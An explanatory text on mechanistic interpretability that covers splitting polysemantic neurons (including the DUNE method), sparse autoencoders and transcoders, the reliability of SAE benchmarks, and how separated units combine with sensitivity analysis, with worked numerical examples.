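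A channel that is relevant to two breeds of dog may respond to dogs in general. Hesse and colleagues therefore average, for each of the two classes, how much every channel in the preceding layer contributes to the channel under study. If the cosine similarity of the two lists of averages is below 0.5, they call the channel polysemantic. In the example, the contributions are (3, 0, 1) for the clock and (0, 3, 1) for the cauliflower, and their cosine similarity is 0.1.

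The researchers picked the threshold of 0.5 by hand. They checked it against WordNet, a database that links words by meaning, and nearly all the pairs of classes below the threshold were also far apart in WordNet.

They then insert a new layer in which three channels replace the polysemantic one. The first channel copies the original weights, except those that mainly serve the second class. The second does the reverse. Weights that serve neither class in particular are now in both channels, so the third channel, called the residual, contains only these weights and connects to the original channel with a weight of −1. In the example the three sets of weights are

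(2, 0, 1), (0, 2, 1) and (0, 0, 1)

For the clock, the channels have values of 4, 1 and 1, and 4 + 1 − 1 gives the original 4.

The method removes a weight from the first new channel if the weight contributes mainly for the second class. To check this, it multiplies the weight's average contribution for the second class by a number ρ between 0 and 1 and tests whether the result is still larger than the weight's contribution for the first class. A program chooses the ρ that makes the two new channels differ most on training images of the two classes.

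Hesse and colleagues applied this to the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50. Channel 1660 is relevant to the classes "digital clock" and "cauliflower", with a cosine similarity of 0.47, just under the threshold. After the split, each new channel behaved much like the original on new pictures of one class and barely responded to the other. Feature visualisation of the original channel showed a mixture of clock parts and cauliflower patterns. The new channels' visualisations were cleaner, though the one for clocks still contained faint cauliflower patterns, perhaps because the two channels share many weights.

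The researchers also measured the new channels' activations as a percentage of the original's, averaged over all the channels they had classified as polysemantic. On images of the first class, the first new channel averaged 114% and the second −9%. On images of the second class, they averaged −21% and 125%. The residual was close to 0% for both classes. The new channels separate the classes clearly, but the percentages for each class would add up to 100 if the split were exact, and they add up to 105 and 104. Hesse and colleagues don't explain the difference. The new channels may leave out a negative bias that the original channel has, but this is only a guess.

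Since the method finds concepts by comparing classes, it can't separate two concepts that both occur in one class, such as the wheels and windows of a car. It also handles only two concepts at a time. Hesse and colleagues expect it to handle more if applied repeatedly, and think it may work better in later layers, where concepts match classes more closely.

### How DUNE divides the weights

Bağcı and colleagues, who include Hesse, developed DUNE (disentangling units with no error) to do this without class labels or a residual channel. It splits each neuron as follows:

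1. Collect the image positions or tokens at which the neuron activates most strongly.
2. For each of them, multiply every incoming weight by the activation it applies to, cⱼ = wⱼqⱼ. This gives a contribution vector, which the program scales to length 1.
3. Cluster the contribution vectors with HDBSCAN. Average the vectors in each cluster, giving more weight to those that clearly belong to it, and scale the average to length 1. Call the result r⁽ᶜ⁾ for cluster c.
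4. Create one subunit per cluster, and divide each of the neuron's weights among the subunits by comparing the clusters' averages.
5. Add the subunits' values to recover the neuron's pre-activation.

The scaling in step 2 makes the clusters depend on which earlier units contributed, and not on how strongly the neuron responded.

Step 4 uses a margin rule. Input j belongs exclusively to a set S of subunits if

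ρ · min |rⱼ⁽ᶜ⁾| over c in S > max |rⱼ⁽ᶜ⁾| over c outside S

The subunits in the smallest set that satisfies this condition share the weight equally, and the others get none. If no set satisfies it, all the subunits share the weight equally.

In the example, the scaled averages are (0.95, 0, 0.32) for clocks and (0, 0.95, 0.32) for cauliflowers. With ρ = 0.5, the clock subunit gets the whole weight for strokes, because 0.5 × 0.95 is more than 0. For brightness, 0.5 × 0.32 is less than 0.32, so each subunit gets half. This produces the weights (2, 0, 0.5) and (0, 2, 0.5) used earlier.

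With more subunits, a weight can be split among only some of them. Suppose three clusters have averages of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1 for an input, again with ρ = 0.5. The first subunit doesn't qualify alone, because ρ times its average is 0.3, which is less than the second average, 0.5. The first two qualify together, because ρ times the second average is 0.25, which is more than the third average, 0.1. Each of these two gets half of the weight, and the third gets none.

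The subunits' biases must also sum to the original neuron's bias. DUNE averages, over all inputs, the fraction of each weight that a subunit received, and gives the subunit that share of the bias. The clock subunit received fractions of 1, 0 and 0.5, so it would get half the bias.

With a smaller ρ, a weight needs a larger lead to become exclusive. For each neuron, the program tries 20 values from 0.05 to 1 and keeps the one for which the subunits respond most strongly to their own clusters compared with the others. When Bağcı and colleagues used the same ρ for every neuron, the average coherence score C varied only between 61.86% and 64.51% for values up to 0.95. It dropped to 50.07% at ρ = 1, where even a tiny lead makes a weight exclusive. Choosing ρ separately for each neuron gave 62.72%, slightly below the best fixed value, which would not be known in advance.

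### The comparison on DINOv2

Bağcı and colleagues tested DUNE mainly on the last layer of DINOv2, an image model trained without labels. For each token, the layer turns 3,072 activations into 768, one per unit. DUNE replaced the layer's 768 units with about eight times as many subunits.

They compared DUNE with methods that learn new units and then use them to reconstruct the layer's activations. One of these is PCA (principal component analysis). Another is Semi-NMF, which writes activations as combinations of learned directions without allowing negative amounts. Most of the others are varieties of SAE. Reconstruction fidelity is

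R² = 1 − Σ(a − â)² / Σ(a − ā)²

where a is an original activation, â its reconstruction and ā the average. The researchers also measured how accurately the model classifies ImageNet photographs with the reconstructed activations. The table gives percentages. Coherence and correlation with prediction are the measures used in the earlier comparison of clustering methods. "Comparisons won" is how often at least two of the three vision-language models preferred a method's units to a rival's.

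| Method | Coherence C | Correlation with prediction | Comparisons won | Accuracy | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original neurons | 36.2 | 10.49 | 42.79 | 84.3 | 100 |
| PCA, 192 units | 32.95 | 14.49 | 53.91 | 81.83 | 84.17 |
| Semi-NMF | 51.18 | 25.67 | 78.12 | 78.28 | 57.17 |
| JumpReLU SAE | 22.59 | 8.13 | 27.27 | 84.27 | 99.97 |
| Archetypal SAE | 51.56 | 33.01 | 55.82 | 81.26 | 84.75 |
| Matching Pursuit SAE | 56.92 | 31.80 | 57.00 | 82.86 | 90.28 |
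| DUNE | 64.85 | 34.09 | 66.88 | 84.29 | 100 |

DUNE raised coherence from 36.2% to 64.85% and left accuracy unchanged. No other method in the comparison came close to doing both. Semi-NMF won more comparisons, but its reconstruction lost 43% of the variance and six percentage points of accuracy. Archetypal SAE's correlation with prediction was about one point below DUNE's, a gap only slightly larger than the standard deviation of DUNE's results across three samples of tokens (0.85). On the test that divides a unit's top images into two clusters, DUNE and Matching Pursuit SAE were practically tied.

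A method can reconstruct a layer accurately without producing coherent units. JumpReLU SAE reconstructed the layer almost perfectly, but its units were less coherent than the original neurons. PCA with all 768 components reconstructed the layer exactly, but its coherence was only 23.38%.

The SAEs and PCA, however, use only the layer's 768 outputs, while DUNE uses the 3,072 activations that produce them. Separating concepts in superposition normally requires a nonlinear rule. DUNE can do it with purely linear subunits partly because the 3,072 neurons have already applied a nonlinear function, so it can separate whatever they keep apart. Access to these activations isn't enough by itself, since a transcoder (a learned replacement for the layer) also uses them and had a coherence of only 35.79%.

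The 768 units are also a weak baseline. They are the values that an MLP block adds to the residual stream, whose axes are arbitrary, so we should expect them to mix concepts. It would help to know how coherent the 3,072 neurons are by themselves. If they are already fairly coherent, much of DUNE's improvement may come from sorting them into groups.

### Other image models and language models

Bağcı and colleagues repeated the comparison with four strong SAEs in eight other settings, including different layers, models and numbers of units. DUNE always kept the original accuracy and generally had the highest coherence, but the vision-language models ranked it first in only four settings.

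DUNE did worst at predicting activations from a label. In a larger version of DINOv2, all four SAEs had correlations above DUNE's 30.24%. In the convolutional network ConvNeXtV2, DUNE's correlation was 18.53%, barely above the original 18.2%, while the best SAE reached 32.97%. DUNE also fell behind all four SAEs on the original DINOv2 layer when every method had four times as many units as the layer, rather than eight times. DUNE led more consistently in coherence, but that score relies on the model's own representations, so I would discount it somewhat.

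The method also runs on language models without modification. In Gemma 3 270M, a small language model, one neuron activated on web page styling and on everyday conversation, and its automatic description was "text describing software development and troubleshooting". DUNE divided it into 24 subunits, whose descriptions included file paths in scripts, font styles, discussions of the Middle East, and dates in system logs.

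The scores for language models are less impressive. In one layer of Gemma, the correlation between actual activations and those predicted from a description rose from 1.5% to 8.3%, which was the highest of the methods compared but still very low. Another test asked a language model to find the one passage in five that doesn't activate a unit. It succeeded 20.3% of the time for the original neurons and 20.8% for DUNE's subunits, compared with 20% for guessing. The best method in the comparison reached 32.3%.

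Bağcı and colleagues attribute part of this to weak activations, which the standard test counts as real responses. When they counted only activations above 75% of a unit's maximum, DUNE's score rose to 38.3%, though one SAE still scored 42.63%. So a subunit's strongest responses have something in common, but its weaker ones often don't. In the language model Qwen3 0.6B, a separate encoder scored slightly lower at telling activating passages from others after the split, at 68.5% compared with 69.8% for the original neurons.

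### Repeatability and cost

A method is hard to trust if it finds different units each time it runs. Bağcı and colleagues ran each method three times on the same DINOv2 data, matched similar units between runs and averaged the cosine similarity of the matched pairs. DUNE scored 91.66%, Archetypal SAE 86.85% and the most basic SAE 13.32%. PCA, which always gives the same result, scored 100%.

DUNE had an easier test than the SAEs, which started each run from different random weights. DUNE has no random starting point, and its runs differed only because the clustering software's arithmetic on a graphics processor isn't perfectly repeatable. But its score is reduced when a neuron gets different numbers of subunits in two runs. For example, a similarity of 0.90 falls to about 0.73 if the neuron gets five subunits in one run and six in the other.

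The clustering settings have a larger effect. In a version with about four times as many units as the original layer, the default settings gave the highest coherence of the nine configurations tested (62.72%) but the lowest correlation with prediction (28.64%). Compressing the contribution vectors before clustering lowered coherence to 54.24% and raised the correlation to 39.18%. Users therefore have to choose settings based on which measure they care about, because the exact sum holds for all of them.

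Splitting the DINOv2 layer with the default settings took 26 to 30 hours on one graphics processor. This only has to be done once, and the researchers say their program is not optimised. The split model took about 17% longer than the original to process images.

### Where the method falls short

DUNE works only on linear layers, including those in MLP blocks, and on 1×1 convolutions, which compute a weighted sum separately at each position. These layers have fixed weights that the method can divide. In an attention head, the weights that combine information from different tokens depend on the input. Bağcı and colleagues leave an extension to attention for future work.

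Since DUNE splits each neuron independently, several neurons can have a subunit for the same concept. Someone who wants to know everything a layer does with dogs may have to find dozens of dog subunits. Removing highly correlated ones would shorten the list, but the sums would no longer be exact.

Most subunits also have nonzero values on most inputs, and some of these values are negative. Unlike an SAE, DUNE therefore doesn't provide a short list of active features for each input. A pre-activation of 4 might be the sum of 6 from a dog subunit and −2 from a violin subunit. The −2 could be evidence that the picture contains no violin, or it could merely cancel part of the dog subunit's value.

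A more serious problem is that the clusters come only from inputs that activate the neuron strongly. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) found that a neuron's highest activations account for a very small part of its causal effect, and that inputs causing lower activations are often very different. Even DUNE's largest sample in the DINOv2 experiments covered only about a sixth of the available tokens.

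If a concept is missing from a neuron's strongest activations, both subunits can end up responding to it after the split. Suppose the neuron in the example has a fourth weight of 2 for car wheels, and no wheels appear among its strongest activations. The average contribution of wheels is then 0 in both clusters, so each subunit gets half of the weight. A car whose wheels give the fourth unit an activation of 1 therefore adds 1 to both the clock subunit and the cauliflower subunit.

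Small accidental contributions could cause a worse problem. If a few clock photographs had wheels in the background, the average contribution from wheels might be 0.02 for clocks and 0.005 for cauliflowers. With ρ = 0.5, the clock subunit would get the whole weight for wheels, because the rule considers only the ratio of the contributions, not their size. The subunit would then respond to both clocks and wheels, but its strongest examples might show only clocks.

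### What an exact sum proves

Because the sum is exact, the subunits account for the neuron's whole pre-activation on every input, including untested ones. If a researcher uses subunits to explain one of the model's answers, no part of the answer can come from a reconstruction error. Semi-NMF does leave a reconstruction error, since it discards 43% of the variance in the DINOv2 layer.

But infinitely many splits preserve the model's output exactly. The weights (5, −3, 0.5) and (−3, 5, 0.5) also add up to (2, 2, 1), and for the clock they give 8 and −4. Random splits are exact too, but they left the coherence of the DINOv2 units about the same. The evidence for DUNE's particular split therefore comes entirely from the tests of coherence and prediction, which are only proxies.

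The sum also doesn't show whether the network treats the concepts differently. The next layer receives 4 for the clock and 4 for the cauliflower, just as it did before the split, and can distinguish them only through other neurons. The subunits show how the neuron reached its value. They also let a researcher change part of that value, as Bağcı and colleagues did in a captioning model, but the change is only as precise as the split. Setting the cauliflower subunit to zero lowers the neuron's value for a cauliflower from 4 to 0.5, but also lowers its value for a clock from 4 to 3.5.

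## Learning a new set of units with sparse autoencoders and transcoders

Splitting a neuron can separate the concepts that share it, but it can't recover a concept that is spread over many neurons. Suppose a language model represents "plural subject" as a direction in which 100 neurons have a weight of 0.1 each. When the concept is present at strength 1, each neuron changes by only 0.1. A subunit that isolated this change perfectly would account for only 1% of the concept.

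A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small auxiliary network that learns a new set of directions to use as units in place of the neurons. Researchers call these units features. An SAE needs only a list of activations, so it can also be useful in the residual stream, where the original axes are arbitrary.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE converts the activations x of one layer into a longer list h of feature activations, then tries to reconstruct x from that list. Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, give the standard form:

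h = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec h + b_dec

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

The first line is the encoder and the second is the decoder. Column j of W_dec is the direction of feature j, and hⱼ is how active that feature is. The loss is the squared reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty, which is a constant λ times the sum of the feature activations.

The triangle from the first section has three feature directions in a layer of two neurons: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Suppose an SAE has these directions in its decoder, its biases are zero and λ is 0.1. If only feature 2 is present, with a value of 2, the two neurons have activations of −1 and 1.73. The table gives the loss for four possible lists of feature activations.

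| Feature activations h | Squared error | Sum of h | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 2, 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.2 |
| 0.5, 2.5, 0.5 | 0 | 3.5 | 0.35 |
| 0, 1.95, 0 | 0.0025 | 1.95 | 0.1975 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The first two lists reconstruct the neurons exactly. The three directions add up to zero, so raising all three features by the same amount doesn't change the reconstruction. Without the penalty, infinitely many lists would be equally good. The penalty favours the one with a single active feature.

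The third list has the lowest loss, although it understates the feature's true value. This bias is called shrinkage, and it grows with λ. SAEs usually keep the decoder's directions at length 1, because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by halving the feature activations and doubling the directions' lengths.

If the encoder measures how far x extends along each direction, its pre-activations are −1, 2 and −1, and ReLU turns them into the first list. When features 1 and 2 both have a value of 1, the encoder outputs 0.5, 0.5 and 0, as in the first section, though 1, 1 and 0 would reconstruct the neuron activations exactly. Older sparse-coding methods search for the best list for each activation separately, which Barez and colleagues say doesn't scale to modern language models. An SAE computes the list in one step, which makes it somewhat less accurate.

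Real SAEs are much larger. For *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained some with 73,728 features on the 2,304-dimensional residual stream of Gemma-2-2B. Training each on 500 million tokens took about 12 hours on one GPU. The features have no names at first, so they need descriptions, just as neurons do.

The method became popular in 2023, when Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity*. Early SAEs on small language models learned features for concepts such as DNA sequences and legal terminology. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a large commercial model, in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, and OpenAI researchers trained SAEs on GPT-4.

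### Other ways to make features sparse

The penalty is meant to limit how many features are active, but it also grows with the size of their activations, which causes the shrinkage. Penalising the number of active features directly would avoid this, but gradient descent can't minimise that number because it doesn't change when an activation changes slightly.

A TopK SAE instead keeps the k largest pre-activations and sets the others to zero. With k = 2, pre-activations of 3, 2.2, 1.8 and 0.3 become 3, 2.2, 0 and 0. Since nothing penalises their size, the remaining values don't shrink. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch of tokens, so a complicated token can have more active features than a simple one.

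A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold τ for each feature:

hⱼ = zⱼ if zⱼ > τⱼ, and 0 otherwise

Here zⱼ is the pre-activation. If every threshold is 0.5, the same four numbers become 3, 2.2, 1.8 and 0. The number of active features can therefore vary from token to token, but the thresholds are harder to train. Barez and colleagues recommend TopK when computing time is short, because the user chooses k directly rather than searching for a good λ.

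A Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls, changes the reconstruction term. The first few features must reconstruct the activations on their own, and so must each of several larger groups that include all the earlier features. If x̂₍ₘ₎ is the reconstruction from the first m features, the reconstruction term is the sum of ‖x − x̂₍ₘ₎‖² over several values of m. This pushes the first features towards general concepts and later ones towards details.

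Archetypal SAEs require each decoder direction to be a weighted average of real activations, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. This keeps the directions close to the data and is meant to make separate training runs agree.

All these variants can have dead features, which are almost never active. According to Barez and colleagues, dead features can make up 10% to 50% of a poorly tuned SAE. One fix is to restart them during training, using inputs that the SAE reconstructs badly.

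### Transcoders

The features of an SAE describe what a layer's output contains, but not how the layer computed it. A transcoder takes the input of an MLP block and predicts the block's output:

h = σ(W_in x_in + b_in)

loss = ‖x_out − (W_out h + b_out)‖² + λ‖h‖₁

For example, an MLP block might add the direction for "Paris" to the residual stream when the input contains both "France" and "capital city". A transcoder could represent this with one feature that has a weight of 1 on each concept and a bias of −1. The feature's activation is 1 if both concepts are present and 0 if only one is. An SAE trained on the block's output could also have a feature for "Paris", but its encoder weights would only show how to recognise "Paris" in the output.

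Barez and colleagues cite studies in which transcoders did at least as well as SAEs on MLP blocks. In the DINOv2 comparison in the previous section, however, the transcoder's units were about as incoherent as the original neurons. Training also requires only that a transcoder's outputs match the MLP block's, so the transcoder may compute them by different steps.

In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. A concept that persists through ten layers then needs only one feature, whereas separate transcoders might need ten. But every feature needs a separate output direction for each layer it can write to, so an 18-layer model requires 18 encoders and 171 decoders, compared with 18 of each for ordinary transcoders. Barez and colleagues put the compute needed to train one for Gemma-2-9B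 at about 3,844 hours on H100 graphics processors.

### The effect of reconstruction error

If the features miss part of a layer's activations, an explanation based on them may miss part of what the model does. Researchers test this by replacing the activations with the reconstruction and running the rest of the model. In *SAEBench*, a set of eight tests for SAEs, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) use the score

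loss recovered = (H* − H₀) / (H − H₀)

where H is the model's normal loss in predicting text, H* is its loss with the reconstruction, and H₀ is its loss when zeros replace the activations.

This score can make a reconstruction look better than it is, mainly because zeros damage the model so badly. Suppose the loss is normally 2, rises to 2.2 with the reconstruction, and rises to 10 with zeros. The score is 97.5%, but the 0.2 rise in loss means the probability of the correct next token typically falls by about 18%.

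Errors also accumulate when several layers are replaced at once. Barez and colleagues describe an 18-layer model in which a cross-layer transcoder's output replaced every MLP block. The resulting model's most likely next token matched the original's on only about half the prompts.

To correct this, researchers can add each layer's error back in for the prompt they are studying. If they also copy the attention patterns and normalisation from the original run, the activations match exactly. But the added error has no interpretation, so any part of the answer that depends on it stays unexplained. Researchers can also fine-tune the language model so that its activations are sparse combinations of an SAE's features. This reduces the mismatch, but the features no longer describe the original model. Splitting neurons with DUNE avoids reconstruction error altogether.

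### Feature splitting and absorption

A larger SAE often has several narrow features where a smaller one has a single broad feature. This is called feature splitting. Barez and colleagues give the example of a feature for "bank" that splits into one for investment banks and another for river banks. That split is useful, but other splits may produce features that detect only particular words.

Splitting happens because a narrow feature can match its inputs more closely without increasing the number of active features. Karvonen and colleagues point out that an SAE with unlimited features could reconstruct everything perfectly with one active feature at a time. It could have a separate feature for every possible activation, which would explain nothing. The width of an SAE therefore partly determines which concepts it finds, much as the distance threshold does when researchers cluster a neuron's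 inputs.

Feature absorption occurs when a specific feature takes over part of a general one. Suppose a layer represents "starts with S" by the direction (1, 0) and "is the word 'short'" by the direction (0, 1). The layer's activation for "short" is then (1, 1). Two separate features would each have an activation of 1, for a total of 2. But the SAE can learn a single feature for "short" in the direction (0.71, 0.71). This feature reconstructs the layer's activation exactly with an activation of 1.41, so the sparsity penalty is lower.

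The "starts with S" feature is then inactive on "short", though it still activates on most other words beginning with S. Every word that activates it begins with S, so examining those words doesn't reveal the exceptions. Researchers look for absorption by training a linear probe, a simple classifier on the layer's activations, to detect the same property. If the probe detects the S in "short" and the feature doesn't, another active feature may have absorbed that property.

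Matryoshka SAEs address this directly. If the first group contains the feature for S but not the one for "short", leaving the S feature inactive gives that group a squared error of 2, while activating it reduces the error to 1. Karvonen and colleagues compared seven SAE variants on Gemma-2-2B and found that Matryoshka had the least absorption in the usual range of sparsity. Absorption worsened as they increased the number of features from about 4,000 to 65,000, but only slightly for Matryoshka. However, Matryoshka reconstructed activations less accurately than TopK and BatchTopK.

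Allowing more features to be active at once also reduces absorption, because the SAE gains less by merging them. But it often makes the features harder for people to interpret. Karvonen and colleagues consider 50 to 150 active features a reasonable compromise.

### Different features from different seeds

Two SAEs with the same design and training data can learn quite different features if they start from different random weights. Barez and colleagues report that often fewer than half of the features match between runs. A 2025 study by Paulo and Belrose found that about 30% matched. Frequent and clear features tend to reappear, while rare ones vary more.

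This can happen because many sets of directions reconstruct the activations about equally well. Korznikov and colleagues demonstrated the problem with artificial data whose true directions they knew. They generated 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each activation from about 20 of them. They then trained SAEs with 3,200 features and a target of 20 active features, so both settings matched the data.

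When all the true features were equally common, BatchTopK explained about 67% of the variance, but only three of the 3,200 true directions had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any direction it learned. JumpReLU and Matryoshka failed in the same way, while TopK recovered 99.9% of the directions. Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its strict limit on active features.

In a more realistic test, some features were thousands of times more common than others. All four variants explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7% to 9%. Nearly all the recovered features were common ones, because rare features contribute little to the total error that training minimizes.

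The test is unrealistic in two ways. Its features occur independently, which should make them easier to separate. It also has only 100 dimensions, which makes separation harder because random directions overlap more, typically by about 0.1, compared with 0.02 in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B. The results still show that high explained variance is poor evidence that an SAE has found the right features.

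Training several SAEs and keeping the features they share makes the results more reliable but takes more compute. Archetypal SAEs also help, as the comparison with DUNE showed. Barez and colleagues describe recent work that fine-tunes the language model together with the SAE while keeping the decoder's directions nearly at right angles to each other. This makes the features easier to recover uniquely, again by changing the model. Two SAEs with the same restriction could still agree on the wrong directions, so agreement between runs doesn't prove that the directions are right.

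### Interpretable features in random networks

An SAE can find features that are easy to interpret even in an untrained network. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of the same models with random weights.

A language model described 100 features from each SAE. It then used each description to judge whether the tokens marked in examples were those that activated the feature. Features from trained and random networks scored similarly in the larger models, but in the smallest model the trained network's features scored noticeably higher.

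As a control, Heap and colleagues ran the trained model with a new random vector for each occurrence of a token, so that a word had no consistent representation. The scores fell close to chance. The test can therefore detect meaningless features, and the features of the random networks respond to something in the input.

One explanation is that the text itself already has sparse structure. If an input is a sparse combination of features, x = Dz, then multiplying it by a random matrix W gives

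Wx = (WD)z

The list z stays the same and only the directions change, so an SAE can still find features for particular words after the input has passed through a random layer. Heap and colleagues also found signs in small experiments that random networks with nonlinear functions make their inputs sparser, but they leave open which explanation matters more.

Heap and colleagues looked for a difference between trained and random models that the scores didn't reflect by measuring how widely a feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In the trained model, the spread increased in later layers, as would be expected if features became more abstract. In the random models, features tended to stay tied to one token or a few. The paper concludes that a high average description score doesn't prove that SAEs find more in trained networks than in random ones, but it doesn't claim that they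 find nothing more. It recommends routinely comparing results with those from random networks and measuring how abstract the features are.

Korznikov and colleagues used a trained language model and randomized parts of the SAE instead. In one version, the decoder's directions could change during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting directions. Its features had a description score of 0.88, compared with 0.90 for a fully trained SAE. For JumpReLU, this version explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for the fully trained SAE.

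These directions are less random than they sound, because training can still change them substantially. A direction can have a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting point and 0.6 with a target at right angles to that point. SAEs with completely fixed random decoders or encoders explained only 58% and 60% of the variance, respectively.

The fixed versions also did worse at editing facts. This test copies feature activations from "Tokyo" to "Paris" and checks whether the model now places Paris in Japan while still giving French as its language. With BatchTopK, the trained SAE scored 0.72 to 0.74, while one with a random decoder scored 0.57 to 0.62. The two scored almost the same when researchers picked the single feature that best recognised a concept, with both at 0.70 in one comparison. With tens of thousands of features to choose from, some will match a concept by chance. Korznikov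 and colleagues present these results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a rejection of the method.

### How far to trust the benchmarks

With SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues tried to move beyond reconstruction error as the main measure of progress. They trained more than 200 SAEs for it, and Matryoshka SAEs scored best on five of the eight tests. A year later, David Chanin, who had helped write the benchmark, examined six of its measures in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) and recommended that researchers stop using two of them.

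One test of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) is spurious correlation removal. Researchers take a classifier that has learned to rely on a misleading clue, such as gender when the task is to identify a profession. They ablate the SAE features most associated with gender and measure whether the classifier improves. Chanin ran this test on artificial data and included a perfect SAE, built from the true features. The perfect SAE scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs.

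The other measure is targeted probe perturbation, which tests whether ablating the features for one class damages only the classifier for that class. At its standard setting, its scores barely correlated with how closely the SAEs' directions matched the true ones. When researchers ablated 500 features, scores on both measures also fell as training continued, as if an untrained SAE were better than a trained one.

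The remaining measures are better, but have trouble telling similar SAEs apart. Chanin trained four versions of Matryoshka three times each, and only seven of 34 scores clearly differed between them, four of which measured reconstruction. On several others, each of the three training runs favoured a different version, so a researcher who trained each version only once could easily misjudge which was best.

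The most reliable measure trains classifiers on a few features at a time, using 113 datasets instead of the five in the original benchmark. The original benchmark's single-feature test can't reliably detect differences smaller than 0.035 between two individual scores. Many published improvements may be too small for such tests to confirm.

Part of Matryoshka's lead in SAEBench came from the two measures that Chanin rejects. Its advantage on absorption is more convincing because it has a clear explanation, although Chanin didn't check that measure. Most of Chanin's tests on real models used only Gemma-2-2B, so the measures may behave differently on other models.

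### Simpler supervised methods, and what SAEs are still good for

Supervised methods learn from examples that people have labelled with the concept of interest. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni et al., 2025) compared classifiers that use SAE features with plain logistic regression on the layer's activations. Chanin reports that the SAE classifiers did worse when labelled data were scarce, when some labels were wrong, and when the test data differed from the training data. One might have expected a good set of features to help in these conditions.

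SAEs also did worse than simpler methods at steering. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) found them less effective than prompting the model or using the difference between its average activations with and without a concept. That year, researchers at Google DeepMind reported similarly negative results on a safety-related detection task and gave SAE research a lower priority, though the company still released SAEs for its Gemma 3 models.

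It isn't very surprising that supervised methods win these comparisons, because logistic regression can use any direction that helps predict the labels. A classifier based on SAE features has to build that direction from features learned for a different purpose, and it can't use information lost in the reconstruction.

SAEs have an advantage over using the original axes one at a time. Karvonen and colleagues found that classifiers reading individual channels of the residual stream had an accuracy of 0.65 in Gemma-2-2B, and all their SAEs clearly beat this. The advantage over MLP neurons is less certain, since Arora and colleagues found that MLP neurons are about as sparse a set of units as SAE features.

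The best reason to use an SAE is that nobody has to name the concepts in advance. Barez and colleagues recommend SAEs for exploring what a model represents, and supervised methods for studying a concept already chosen. For example, someone could notice an unexpected feature with an SAE, then collect labelled examples and train a probe to detect it more reliably. Researchers also compare two models with crosscoders, which learn one set of features from the activations of both and can reveal differences that nobody predicted.

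Cirillo and colleagues warn that an SAE may have no feature for the concept a researcher wants, which is a particular problem when the goal is to remove a bias or an unwanted concept. The artificial tests suggest that rare concepts are the most likely to be missing. Not finding a feature for a concept is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't represent it.

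## Using separated units and sensitivity analysis together

Researchers can separate a neuron into parts they can name, and use sensitivity analysis to measure how much each part affects the model's answer. A small calculation with the neuron from the section on splitting shows why they need both methods.

### The clock and cauliflower neuron

This neuron has a value of 4 for both a clock and a cauliflower. For the clock, its clock subunit has a value of 3.5 and its cauliflower subunit has a value of 0.5. For the cauliflower, these values are swapped. Suppose the neuron's weight into the next layer is 1, so the output F equals the neuron's value. The table gives influence scores for the picture of the clock. For the last column, we replace each value with its average over the two pictures, which is 4 for the neuron and 2 for each subunit.

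| | Value | Gradient | Activation times gradient | Effect of ablation by zero | Effect of ablation by average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole neuron | 4 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Clock subunit | 3.5 | 1 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Cauliflower subunit | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 |

The two subunits have the same gradient because the network adds them, so a small increase in either has the same effect on everything that follows. Raw gradients therefore cannot rank the subunits of any neuron split this way. Ablation and activation times gradient can, because both account for the size of each subunit's activation.

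The last column shows that the neuron's two subunits differ between the pictures, but the differences cancel before they reach the next layer. A researcher who looked only at the subunits' scores might wrongly conclude that the network uses the neuron to distinguish clocks from cauliflowers.

Cancellation can also hide a neuron from a search that ranks whole neurons by influence. Suppose that on another picture the neuron's two parts contribute +3 and −3. Its value is 0, so activation times gradient is 0, and ablating the whole neuron changes nothing. But removing the positive part changes the output from 0 to −3, and removing the negative part changes it to 3.

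If a ReLU follows the sum, the methods disagree. Removing the negative part still raises the output to 3, but removing the positive part leaves it at 0. Software usually sets the gradient of ReLU at 0 to 0, so activation times gradient gives both parts a score of 0. Shapley values give 1.5 to the positive part and −1.5 to the negative one.

Large opposing scores can also come from a bad split, such as the earlier one whose parts are 8 and −4 for the clock. Activation times gradient would then make the cauliflower part appear to strongly oppose the neuron's response to clocks, and we could not tell from the scores that the parts mean little.

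The reverse problem arises if the neuron's weight in the next layer is 0. The subunits keep the same values, top pictures and coherence scores, but none of them has any influence.

### A joint procedure

Researchers can combine the two kinds of analysis in four steps:

1. Separate a layer into units, for example by splitting its neurons or training an SAE. Ordinary neurons may do if they are already selective enough.
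2. Label the units, checking each label against weak activations as well as strong ones.
3. Rank the units by their influence on a chosen output, using a score that takes activation into account.
4. Intervene on the highest-ranking units with a given label. The behaviour that depends on the concept should change, and other behaviour should not.

Ranking before labelling saves work, because most units have little effect on any given answer. The last step, removing a unit, tests both its label and its ranking. If removing a "clock" unit also stops the model from recognising cauliflowers, the unit does more than its label describes. If removing it changes nothing, the gradient may have overestimated its influence, or other units may be able to compensate for its loss.

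### Clear labels and large effects

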